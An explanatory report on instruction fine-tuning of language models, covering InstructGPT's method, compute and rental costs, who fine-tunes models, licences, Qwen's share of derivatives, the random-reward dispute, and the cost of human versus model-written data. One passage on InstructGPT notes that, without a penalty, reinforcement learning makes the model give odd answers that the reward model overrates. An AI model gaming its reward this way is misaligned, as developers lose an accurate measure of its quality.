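# Instruction fine-tuning of language models: who does it, with what resources, and how the results compare

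## What fine-tuning does and who does it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and it stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. *Lecture 1*, a set of slides from an online course on the subject, puts the usual amount of text at 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model.

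A base model continues text, which often doesn't answer the user's request. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI asked two models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. The base model, GPT-3, replied with three more writing assignments, including one about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods. The fine-tuned version, InstructGPT, began the story. The researchers chose this request to illustrate the difference, but they did not select among the models' answers. GPT-3's reply is a sensible prediction because writing exercises on the web often appear in lists. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses how the text would continue if it appeared on a random webpage.

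Today's base models stray from the prompt less than GPT-3 did, because developers now mix more varied and more question-like material into the later part of pretraining, but they still tend to keep writing after they have answered. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, from the same course, shows the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly gives George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain.

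Post-training, often called "fine-tuning", is all the training that comes after the base model. Its first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good answers to example requests. SFT uses the same arithmetic as pretraining on different text. Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better, which people can often give more easily than they can write a good answer. A reward model is a second model that learns from these judgements to score any answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

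### InstructGPT and the three-step method

OpenAI combined these steps into a general method for training InstructGPT, which became the default model for its developer customers in January 2022. Earlier researchers had used the same steps for narrow tasks such as summarising. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied them to whatever customers typed, with the help of about 40 contractors.

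The contractors first wrote example answers. The training set held 12,725 requests with these demonstrations, and customers had supplied only 1,430 of the requests. The total somewhat overstates the variety, because the researchers built several training examples from one instruction by changing the samples that went with it. They then trained GPT-3 on this set for sixteen passes. By the usual test, the model had begun to memorise after the first pass, yet human ratings of its answers kept improving.

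For the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 requests. Ranking yields far more data than the count of requests suggests: four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the set held somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. On these the researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

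loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, σ gives 0.88: the reward model puts the chance that a person would prefer it at 88%. Training pushes that probability up for the choices people really made.

The third step needed no human labels. The model answered 31,144 further customer requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the model towards higher scores. Without a constraint, the model learns to give odd answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's token probabilities moved away from those of the SFT model. They also mixed in some ordinary pretraining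 text, because reinforcement learning on customer requests alone had lowered the model's scores on reading comprehension and translation tests.

The method became famous because contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written introduction with examples to get it to follow instructions. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had much the same preferences.

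The ratings measured which answers people preferred on the kinds of request OpenAI's customers sent, not whether the small model was more capable than the large one. On TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The preferences were also those of a particular group of contractors with particular instructions, and often of a single contractor. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

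In the same paper, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which combine existing language tests with written instructions. Both versions performed slightly worse than the model fine-tuned on only the 12,725 demonstrations, a set about one-eightieth the size. The demonstrations more closely resembled real use. Public tests lean towards classification and short-answer questions, which made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

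Fine-tuning took far less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a machine doing 10^15 operations a second for a full day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning run took 60, or about 0.1% and 1.6% as much. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI concluded that fine-tuning with so little compute and data can teach a model few new capabilities and mostly "unlocks" those the base model already had.

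That was a fair reading of InstructGPT, but it does not carry over unchanged to the much longer reinforcement learning runs of recent years. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models that learned chess, where a program can check every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, along with some wrong ones. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning also rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for their 20-million-parameter model. Chess is very different from conversation, and their largest model had a billion parameters, so the exact shares will not transfer, but the trend matches what large labs have done since.

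Developers replaced nearly every part of InstructGPT's recipe within about four years, according to Nathan Lambert, a former post-training researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. He says model-written answers have largely replaced human demonstrations, and reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Many developers turned to direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and then to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer.

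### From operations to dollars

One rule of thumb covers the computing cost of nearly all this training:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4 more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses this count and leaves out the smaller amount of computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those the rule counts only the parameters in use.

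GPT-3 is a good check. Its training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of 8.64 × 10^19 operations each, or about 3.1 × 10^23 operations in total. Dividing that by 6 and by the model's 175 billion parameters gives about 300 billion tokens, the amount of text OpenAI used.

Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Shen and colleagues apply the rule to pretraining and SFT, and for reinforcement learning they add the compute used to generate these attempts, called rollouts. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts 6 operations per parameter and token for reinforcement learning too, which covers training on the rollouts but not generating them. Published compute figures for reinforcement learning can therefore differ by a third or more solely because of what they include.

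Dividing the number of operations by the chip's speed gives the time in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). The Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor from 2022 that many groups still rent, can in principle do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training. Real training runs lose much of that speed while the chip waits for data or for other chips. At 40% of the peak, a reasonable figure for a well-run job, one petaflop/s-day takes 60 H100-hours. Multiplying the hours by the hourly rental price gives the cost in dollars. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 an hour for actual rentals in mid-October 2026, against a median advertised price of $3.53.

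The table applies these numbers to the three runs above and to a typical small job, training an 8-billion-parameter model for three passes over 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each.

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | H100-hours at 40% of peak | Rent at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 218,000 | $600,000 |
| InstructGPT, reinforcement learning | 60 | 3,600 | $9,900 |
| InstructGPT, SFT | 4.9 | 290 | $800 |
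| Small SFT job, 8 billion parameters | 0.008 | 0.5 | $1.40 |

These figures use late-2026 prices for older work, and OpenAI paid more and used slower chips. They also cover only the final run, which produced the released model. Development compute, used for experiments, tests and failed attempts, is extra and can exceed the compute for the final run. Wages are also extra, and forty contractors would cost far more than $9,900.

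SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices rose 40% as demand for AI models jumped in 2026, which is unusual for a chip that newer ones have surpassed twice. For the newest generation, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median advertised price of $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier. Newer chips do more work per hour, so a higher hourly price doesn't necessarily make a fine-tuning run more expensive.

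### Hobbyists, independent labs and large labs

Fine-tuning a model can cost anywhere from about a dollar to many millions, so very different people do it. Hobbyists are individuals and volunteer communities who work on their own or cheaply rented hardware. TheDrummer, a pseudonymous developer, publishes models for fiction and role-play. The volunteer group Anthracite made the Magnum series, which imitates the prose of Anthropic's Claude models. Many hobbyists already own a gaming card and pay only for electricity. Others rent consumer cards, and GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists the RTX 4090 from 6 cents an hour. Such minimum prices are hard to get in practice (the same tracker lists an H100 for 16 cents), but even at ten times the minimum, a hundred hours on an RTX 4090 would cost $60. A hobbyist's project usually costs between nothing and a few thousand dollars.

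Independent labs are universities, nonprofits and small companies that publish models without a frontier lab's budget. Ai2, a nonprofit in Seattle, makes the Olmo models and publishes their data and code. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, and Nous Research, a start-up, makes the Hermes series. These groups use clusters, and a cluster of 256 H100s costs about half a million dollars a month at the October price. Projects cost from thousands of dollars for a single academic experiment to a few million for a complete family of models.

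Large labs such as OpenAI, Google and China's DeepSeek train leading base models and post-train them at industrial scale. They seldom publish what they spend on post-training, but renting 10,000 H100s for one month would cost about $20 million, not counting wages or data. They differ from independent labs largely in how many people can work in parallel. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models for its V4, released in April 2026, and then merged their skills into one model. With this method, a separate team can build each specialist. Ai2 could not organise work on that scale, according to Lambert, and the simple recipe of its Olmo 3 model reflects the size of its staff as much as scientific judgement.

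The boundaries between the groups are loose. Nous Research began as a circle of volunteers who met online and later raised venture capital, so it has belonged to two of the groups. The groups also don't divide strictly by money. Microsoft is among the richest companies in the world, but its MAI-Thinking-1 of June 2026 combined only three specialists, which Lambert attributes to the difficulty of getting a new team going.

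The groups also depend on one another's work. Hobbyists nearly always start from a model released by a large lab, and so get pretraining they could never pay for. Ai2 pretrains its own base models, but most of the data for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning consists of answers from two Chinese model families, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek. A small group's budget therefore leaves out most of what went into its model, and a comparison of budgets with results has to account for what others paid.

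## Choosing a model to start from

Almost everyone outside the large labs starts from a model that someone else has pretrained, mainly because pretraining is expensive. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, the low end of the usual range, takes 2.4 × 10^23 operations, at 6 operations per parameter per token. That is about 167,000 H100-hours, or $460,000 at the October 2026 rental price, and 50 trillion tokens would cost ten times as much. A small SFT job on a model of the same size costs $1.40. Pretraining also requires a team that can filter trillions of tokens of text and keep hundreds of chips working together for weeks.

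Most small groups that pretrained their own model would spend the money and end up with something worse than they could have downloaded for free. The best open-weight models reach similar scores to the leading closed ones on some tests two to five months later, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about an autumn survey by Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open-weight models. Ai2 and the Swiss universities behind Apertus still pretrain their own models, partly so that they can publish exactly what went into them.

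### Version, size, context and language

Developers often publish both a base model and a post-trained version, usually labelled "Instruct" or "Chat". The post-trained version can already hold a conversation, and it may have had months of preference training and reinforcement learning that a small group could not repeat. A few thousand examples are often enough to change its tone, format or the subjects it handles well, so it suits most hobbyists and companies. However, it comes with its developer's choices about what to refuse and how to phrase things, and further training can damage skills that were expensive to produce.

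A base model has fewer of these habits, so it suits people who want an unusual prose style and researchers who want to measure the effect of their own training. But they need enough data to teach the model everything else, including when to stop writing. Sometimes the base model isn't available. OpenAI, for example, released its 2025 gpt-oss models only in post-trained form.

Larger models generally contain more knowledge, but they have to fit in memory. A parameter usually takes two bytes, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes to load and more to train. A model's name often includes the relevant numbers. In early December 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published Qwen4-35B-A3B-FP8, which has 35 billion parameters, uses 3 billion of them for each token, and stores each parameter in 8 bits, or one byte. Using only 3 billion at a time makes the model fast, but all 35 billion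 still have to be in memory. In June 2026 Hugging Face (2026) added a filter that lists only the models that will run on a given graphics card or chip, though a model that passes the filter may still be too large to fine-tune on the same hardware.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much worse smaller models perform, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. The best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top model, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below. The gap can be much smaller on a narrow task. Hugging Face (2026) observes in its spring survey that fine-tuning often closes the gap between small and frontier models quickly, but it gives no measurements.

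Hobbyists also depend on which sizes developers release. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai, four Chinese developers of leading open-weight models, release almost no models below 70 billion parameters, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Qwen releases models across the whole range of sizes.

Context length is the number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting both the request and the answer. Someone fine-tuning a model to work on contracts or large programs needs a long context, while a customer-service model may need very little. The advertised maximum can be misleading, so it is safer to test a candidate at the length the job requires. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

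Language coverage is harder to fix after pretraining. A model whose trillions of pretraining tokens included little Swahili will not become fluent in it from ten thousand example answers. Its tokenizer will probably also split Swahili words into more tokens than English ones, so the same text takes longer to process and fills more of the context window. Hugging Face found that models are typically most popular in the region that produced them, and that developers often choose the models that represent their languages best.

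### What the licences allow

The licence determines whether a fine-tuner may sell or republish the result, and on what conditions. Five licences cover most of the range:

| Licence | Example | Main conditions for a fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Z.ai's GLM-4.5 | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
| Apache 2.0 | Most open-weight Qwen models | Keep the notices and mark changed files; includes rights to the developer's patents |
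| OpenMDW | poolside's Laguna-S-2.1 | Keep the licence and notices |
| Modified MIT | Moonshot's Kimi K2 | As MIT, but products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Display "Built with Llama", begin the new model's name with "Llama" and follow Meta's use policy; companies that had over 700 million monthly users at its release need Meta's permission |

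For a hobbyist or a small company, the first three licenses are nearly equivalent. MIT and Apache 2.0 were written for software long before large language models existed, so it is not entirely clear how they apply to a file of trained parameters. OpenMDW explicitly covers AI models, and Interconnects describes it as similar to Apache 2.0 but with better legal backing for this purpose.

Developers change their licence terms from one release to the next. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence in 2025, but Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, lists GLM-5.3 of September 2026 under its own licence. Meta used its own licence for Llama 3.1 but released Muse-Glimmer-30B under Apache 2.0. Terms can also differ between sizes of the same model. Most of the Qwen2.5 models of 2024 used Apache 2.0, but the 3-billion-parameter one excluded commercial use. The original terms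 also apply to derivatives, so a model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 remains under Meta's licence however much new training it has had, and a merge of two models has to satisfy both licences.

A permissive licence does not give access to the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source.

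### Which models people build on

Most new fine-tunes now start from Qwen. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked derivatives (published models made from another model) of about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, though the latter figure may be unusually high because Qwen3.5 came out that month. The turning point was the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, just after the release of Llama 3.1, and then fell to 11%. Lambert and Brand describe a steadier level for Qwen of 40% or more since May 2025, with Llama and Google's Gemma at about 10% each despite few new releases.

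Quality can't fully explain which models people choose to fine-tune. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* attributes the success of Chinese models mainly to quality, because they have been the smartest open models on most benchmarks for over a year. But nearly all of the Chinese models' 70% share of new derivatives in February 2026 was Qwen's, and DeepSeek's highly regarded models contributed very little. Few people have the hardware to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The AI Wire, summarising Hugging Face's summer report of August 2026, gives reasons that fit better: Qwen releases models regularly, in many sizes and under Apache 2.0.

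Estimates of the total number of Qwen derivatives range from 113,000 to over 300,000, and they differ in date and in what they include. A model's Hugging Face page can carry a tag naming its parent, and both Hugging Face and Lambert and Brand rely on these tags. Lambert and Brand then remove models with five downloads or fewer, as well as copies in GGUF and MLX, two formats for running models on personal computers. Converting a model to either format involves no new training. Even after filtering, spam inflated Qwen's share in June 2024.

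Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026. The summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives a total of 151,448, growing by 180 to 210 a day. That rate accounts for most of the increase since March. At the same rate, the total would reach 171,000 to 174,000 by the end of November, when 凤凰网 reports a figure above 170,000, so the three figures are probably the same measure at different dates. The total seems to include converted copies, since The AI Wire mentions 28,531 GGUF versions of Qwen models, which would be nearly a fifth of the summer count.

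Hugging Face's March figure rises to over 200,000 when it includes every model with a Qwen tag. Part of the difference may come from intermediaries such as Unsloth, an account that republishes models in compressed and ready-to-train form, because a fine-tune may name Unsloth's copy as its parent rather than Qwen's original. The figure of more than 300,000 comes from an emailed Alibaba statement, which Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* without giving a counting method. That figure could include models on ModelScope, Alibaba's own platform. Hugging Face's figures exclude models that companies fine-tune and keep to themselves.

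Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were also based on Chinese models, according to the summer report. The AI Wire and 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, report the same finding. The Chinese article adds that "based on" includes compression, format conversion and adaptation to particular chips as well as fine-tuning. The chipmaker AMD, for example, uploaded many converted versions of very large models but no original of that size. The main American originals were Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. The finding is good evidence that few American organisations pretrain open models of this size, but much weaker evidence that they compete by fine-tuning Chinese ones, since many of the releases may contain no new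 training.

### When nobody knows what the model has seen

Because so many people start from Qwen, a peculiarity of its undisclosed training data can affect a large body of research. In 2025, Shao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model improved even when they gave rewards at random, for format alone, or for wrong answers.

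*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute that followed, reports results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Someone who tested a new reward on this model alone could easily have seen a 20-point gain and concluded that the reward worked.

Qwen2.5's web-scale pretraining data may have included common benchmark questions, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's own technical report acknowledges possible contamination. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release. On newly generated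 arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable improvements. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that useless rewards push the model away from reasoning and towards retrieving memorized answers.

Another explanation is clipping, which limits how far one training step can change a token's probability. The limit is a percentage of the current probability, so a rare token soon reaches it, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. Random rewards combined with clipping can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to work through problems by writing code, which often helps it reach the right answer. Critics calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and they report that random rewards also improve models from other families.

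The first experiments had found little or no improvement in Llama and OLMo 2, Ai2's fully open model, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found a large one. The researchers gave an intermediate version of OLMo 2 an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem, and rewarded its responses by coin toss. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The training contained no actual problems, so the model could not have been recalling their answers. Some of the gain may have come from learning to put the answer where the grading program looks for it, because the instruction specified a format.

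*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Even without knowing the cause, fine-tuners can repeat the training with random rewards and credit their own method only with any improvement beyond what the random rewards produce. They can also try the method on a second model family and test on questions written after both models were released. With a fully open model such as OLMo 2, they can search the training data for the test questions.

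## Getting the instruction data

After choosing a model, a group needs requests paired with good answers. It can ask volunteers or its own staff to write them, pay specialists, have the model generate them, or collect answers from a stronger model. An example can cost several hundred dollars if a lawyer writes it and less than a cent if a model does. In most of the large open collections of 2025 and 2026, models wrote most of the answers.

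### Volunteers and staff

OpenAssistant was the best-known attempt to collect the data for free. LAION, a German nonprofit, set up a website where anyone could write a request, answer someone else's, or rate an answer. Several people could reply to the same message, so the conversations formed trees. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues report that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages and gave 461,292 quality ratings.

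Volunteers write about what interests them, in the languages they speak. English and Spanish make up about 70% of the OpenAssistant messages, and most of the other 33 languages have very few. Among the volunteers who answered a survey, 89% were men and the median age was 26. There are also fewer usable examples than messages, since the messages include the requests themselves and many poor answers. Ai2 kept 7,132 OpenAssistant conversations in the 939,344-example training set for Tülu 3, its 2024 post-trained model.

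In March and April 2023, more than 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks wrote about 15,000 examples for its Dolly 2.0 model, with prizes for the top contributors. Databricks had trained the first Dolly on answers from an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its answers to build a competing model. The employee-written examples let customers use Dolly 2.0 commercially.

If each example took twenty minutes and an employee costs $60 an hour, the staff time for Dolly's data cost Databricks $300,000. The employees were not specialists in most of their topics, and they took much of their reference text from Wikipedia, along with any errors in it.

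### The companies that sell human expertise

Large labs buy human work from companies that recruit specialists, and some of these companies have become very large. Mercor, founded in 2023, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from developers of leading models, and Mercor names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers. Its annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by June, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Mercor would have taken in about $170 million in June, more than a quarter of its half-year total.

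Most of this money goes to the people doing the work. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. That would be about $410 million for the first half of 2026. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's co-founder, Foody (2026), writes of more than five million experts in its network "getting paid" to train models. Split equally, the $410 million would come to about $80 each for the six months, so most of the network must work for Mercor rarely or not at all.

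Surge AI, founded in 2020, grew without outside investors. Nguyen (2025), in *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire*, reports that it had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and, by its founder's count, works with more than a million contractors. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives revenue of $1.4 billion for 2025 but doesn't name a source. Surge recruits doctors, lawyers and research scientists, and its customers overlap heavily with Mercor's.

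Scale AI, the older rival, reports that 2025 was its best year for revenue, with over $1 billion in new business (Scale AI, 2026), though that figure isn't the same as revenue and covers software applications as well as data. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company for $14 billion, and Scale's founder left to lead Meta's new superintelligence lab, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Meta's competitors then had reason to be careful about buying from Scale, because an order for training data can reveal what a lab is working on. Investors are still funding smaller suppliers such as Snorkel AI, which raised $350 million in September 2026 at a $3.5 billion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

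Recruiters for this work advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The average contractor probably earns much less, since these rates are for scarce skills. Most participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, are still generalists, though experts now make up 30%.

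The suppliers' revenue is a poor measure of what labs spend on instruction data because it includes payment for other work. Besides writing example answers, specialists grade models' answers, compare pairs of answers for preference training, and write tests. Mercor also builds simulated workplaces where models practise tasks through reinforcement learning.

Paying people doesn't guarantee human-written data. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task. Companies that supply experts vet people more carefully, but a contractor on a fixed fee still gains by letting a chatbot write the answer. Outsourcing also creates a security risk. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after an attack on Mercor's software supply chain in March 2026, and had not resumed it by late July,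 according to 茄子.

Mercor has told investors that developers of leading models will account for less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Foody argues that businesses can post-train a capable open model with a fraction of a frontier lab's resources, and Mercor wants to sell them the data and tests. If this sales forecast is roughly right, the experts who now work mainly for large labs will also write data for much smaller fine-tuning projects.

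### Examples that models write

In late 2022, Wang, Kordi and colleagues showed in *Self-Instruct* that a model could generate most of its own training set. They wrote 175 example tasks by hand. A program then prompted GPT-3 for more, giving it eight tasks at a time as examples, usually six written by people and two that GPT-3 had written earlier. The program discarded any new instruction whose wording was too close to an existing one, and GPT-3 wrote inputs and answers for the rest. Many rounds of this produced about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples, for roughly $600 in OpenAI fees.

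When the researchers checked 200 of the examples, 92% of the instructions made sense, but only 58% of the answers were correct. Training GPT-3 on the full set still raised its score on a collection of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. The score measures how much of an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a model can raise its score by producing the right kind of response. GPT-3 could learn to do that even from examples with many factual mistakes. Because it had written the answers itself, it could not learn new facts from them.

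Three months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford used almost the same procedure with a different teacher model. For *Alpaca* (2023), they had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples for less than $500, then trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89. The result showed that a university group could build a convincing assistant for a few hundred dollars, but not that the small model was generally as capable as text-davinci-003, since the judges were five of the student authors and most of the requests were short and everyday.

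Self-Instruct trained a model on its own answers. Using a stronger model's answers instead turned the method into distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs or output probabilities. Most open training sets now use distillation. Developers collect requests from forums, records of real chats or another model, and have the stronger model answer each one, often several times. Programs then remove duplicates, broken answers and questions that also appear in the tests. For mathematics and programming, they can also check the answers and discard those they find to be wrong.

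Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than a thousand experiments to design OpenThoughts3, an open collection of 1.2 million reasoning examples. They found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests they cared about. Collecting several answers to the same question also worked well, which is useful when good questions are harder to find than good answers. In *Q&A 3*, where he answers questions about his online course, Lambert likewise says that whether distilled data is good depends on the teacher, the student, the filtering and how the answers were generated.

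The student also inherits the teacher's mistakes, refusals and phrasing. Some distilled models give their teacher's name as their own. Imitating a stronger model's style is easier than matching its ability, so distilled models can seem more capable than they are.

A lab with the strongest model has no better model to copy, so it relies more on people and on its own model's best answers. DeepSeek made about 600,000 reasoning examples for R1 by having an intermediate version answer questions many times and keeping the correct, readable answers. It added 200,000 examples of other kinds and trained R1 on the full set, most of which came from the model itself. DeepSeek also used the full set to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, which were therefore learning from a stronger model.

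### The price of 50,000 examples

This rough comparison assumes 50,000 examples, each with an answer of about 500 tokens, or 375 words. It also assumes that a generalist contractor spends half an hour on each example and earns $30 an hour, while a software engineer or attorney spends an hour and earns the rate advertised in October 2026. If the supplier pays contractors two-thirds of what it charges, as Mercor does, the customer pays 1.5 times the contractor's wage.

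The model in this comparison costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. It reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and samples for each example. These prices, the generalist's wage and all the working times are assumptions, which a reader can replace with current figures.

| Writer | Cost per example | Cost of 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist contractor, half an hour | $22.50 | $1.1 million |
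| Software engineer, one hour | $180 | $9 million |
| Attorney, one hour | $600 | $30 million |
| Model, 500-token answers | $0.0035 | $175 |
| Model, 10,000-token reasoning answers | $0.051 | $2,550 |

The generalists cost more than 6,000 times as much as the model for answers of the same length. They would also need 25,000 hours, about twelve years of full-time work for one person, while the model could finish in a day or less. The human cost is in line with Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025), which put a human judgement between two answers at $5 to $20 and a model's at less than a cent. Writing an answer takes longer than choosing one, so it should cost at least as much.

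A group that generates examples with a model can still spend most of its data budget on people, because checking them can cost more than generating them. If generalists spend ten minutes checking each of 1,000 examples, a sample of 2%, the check costs $7,500, over forty times as much as generating the whole set. Even if the model writes four answers to each request and a program keeps the best, generating the set costs only $700.

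### A thousand examples or a million

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta and several universities argued that 1,000 carefully prepared examples are enough to turn a strong base model into a good assistant. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote or selected the other 250 by hand in a consistent style. They trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on this set, without preference training or reinforcement learning. Their explanation, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", is that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. OpenAI had drawn a similar conclusion from InstructGPT.

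People compared LIMA's answers with other models' on 300 requests. They preferred LIMA to a 65-billion-parameter model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which is good evidence that careful selection can matter more than quantity. Against GPT-4, LIMA won 18% of the time, tied 25% and lost 57%. The figure usually quoted is that LIMA's answer was as good or better 43% of the time, which combines the wins and ties.

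The researchers also tested quantity more directly, with a 7-billion-parameter model. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 32,000 examples barely changed ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers. However, every example came from Stack Exchange, and adding examples from many kinds of task might help more than adding answers from one website. A small amount of data can also make a large difference when it teaches a missing skill. Adding 30 multi-turn conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in such conversations from 45% to 76%.

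Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues made a similar case for reasoning in *s1* (2025). They gathered 59,000 difficult questions with worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each one. They then chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost $19 at the October 2026 price.

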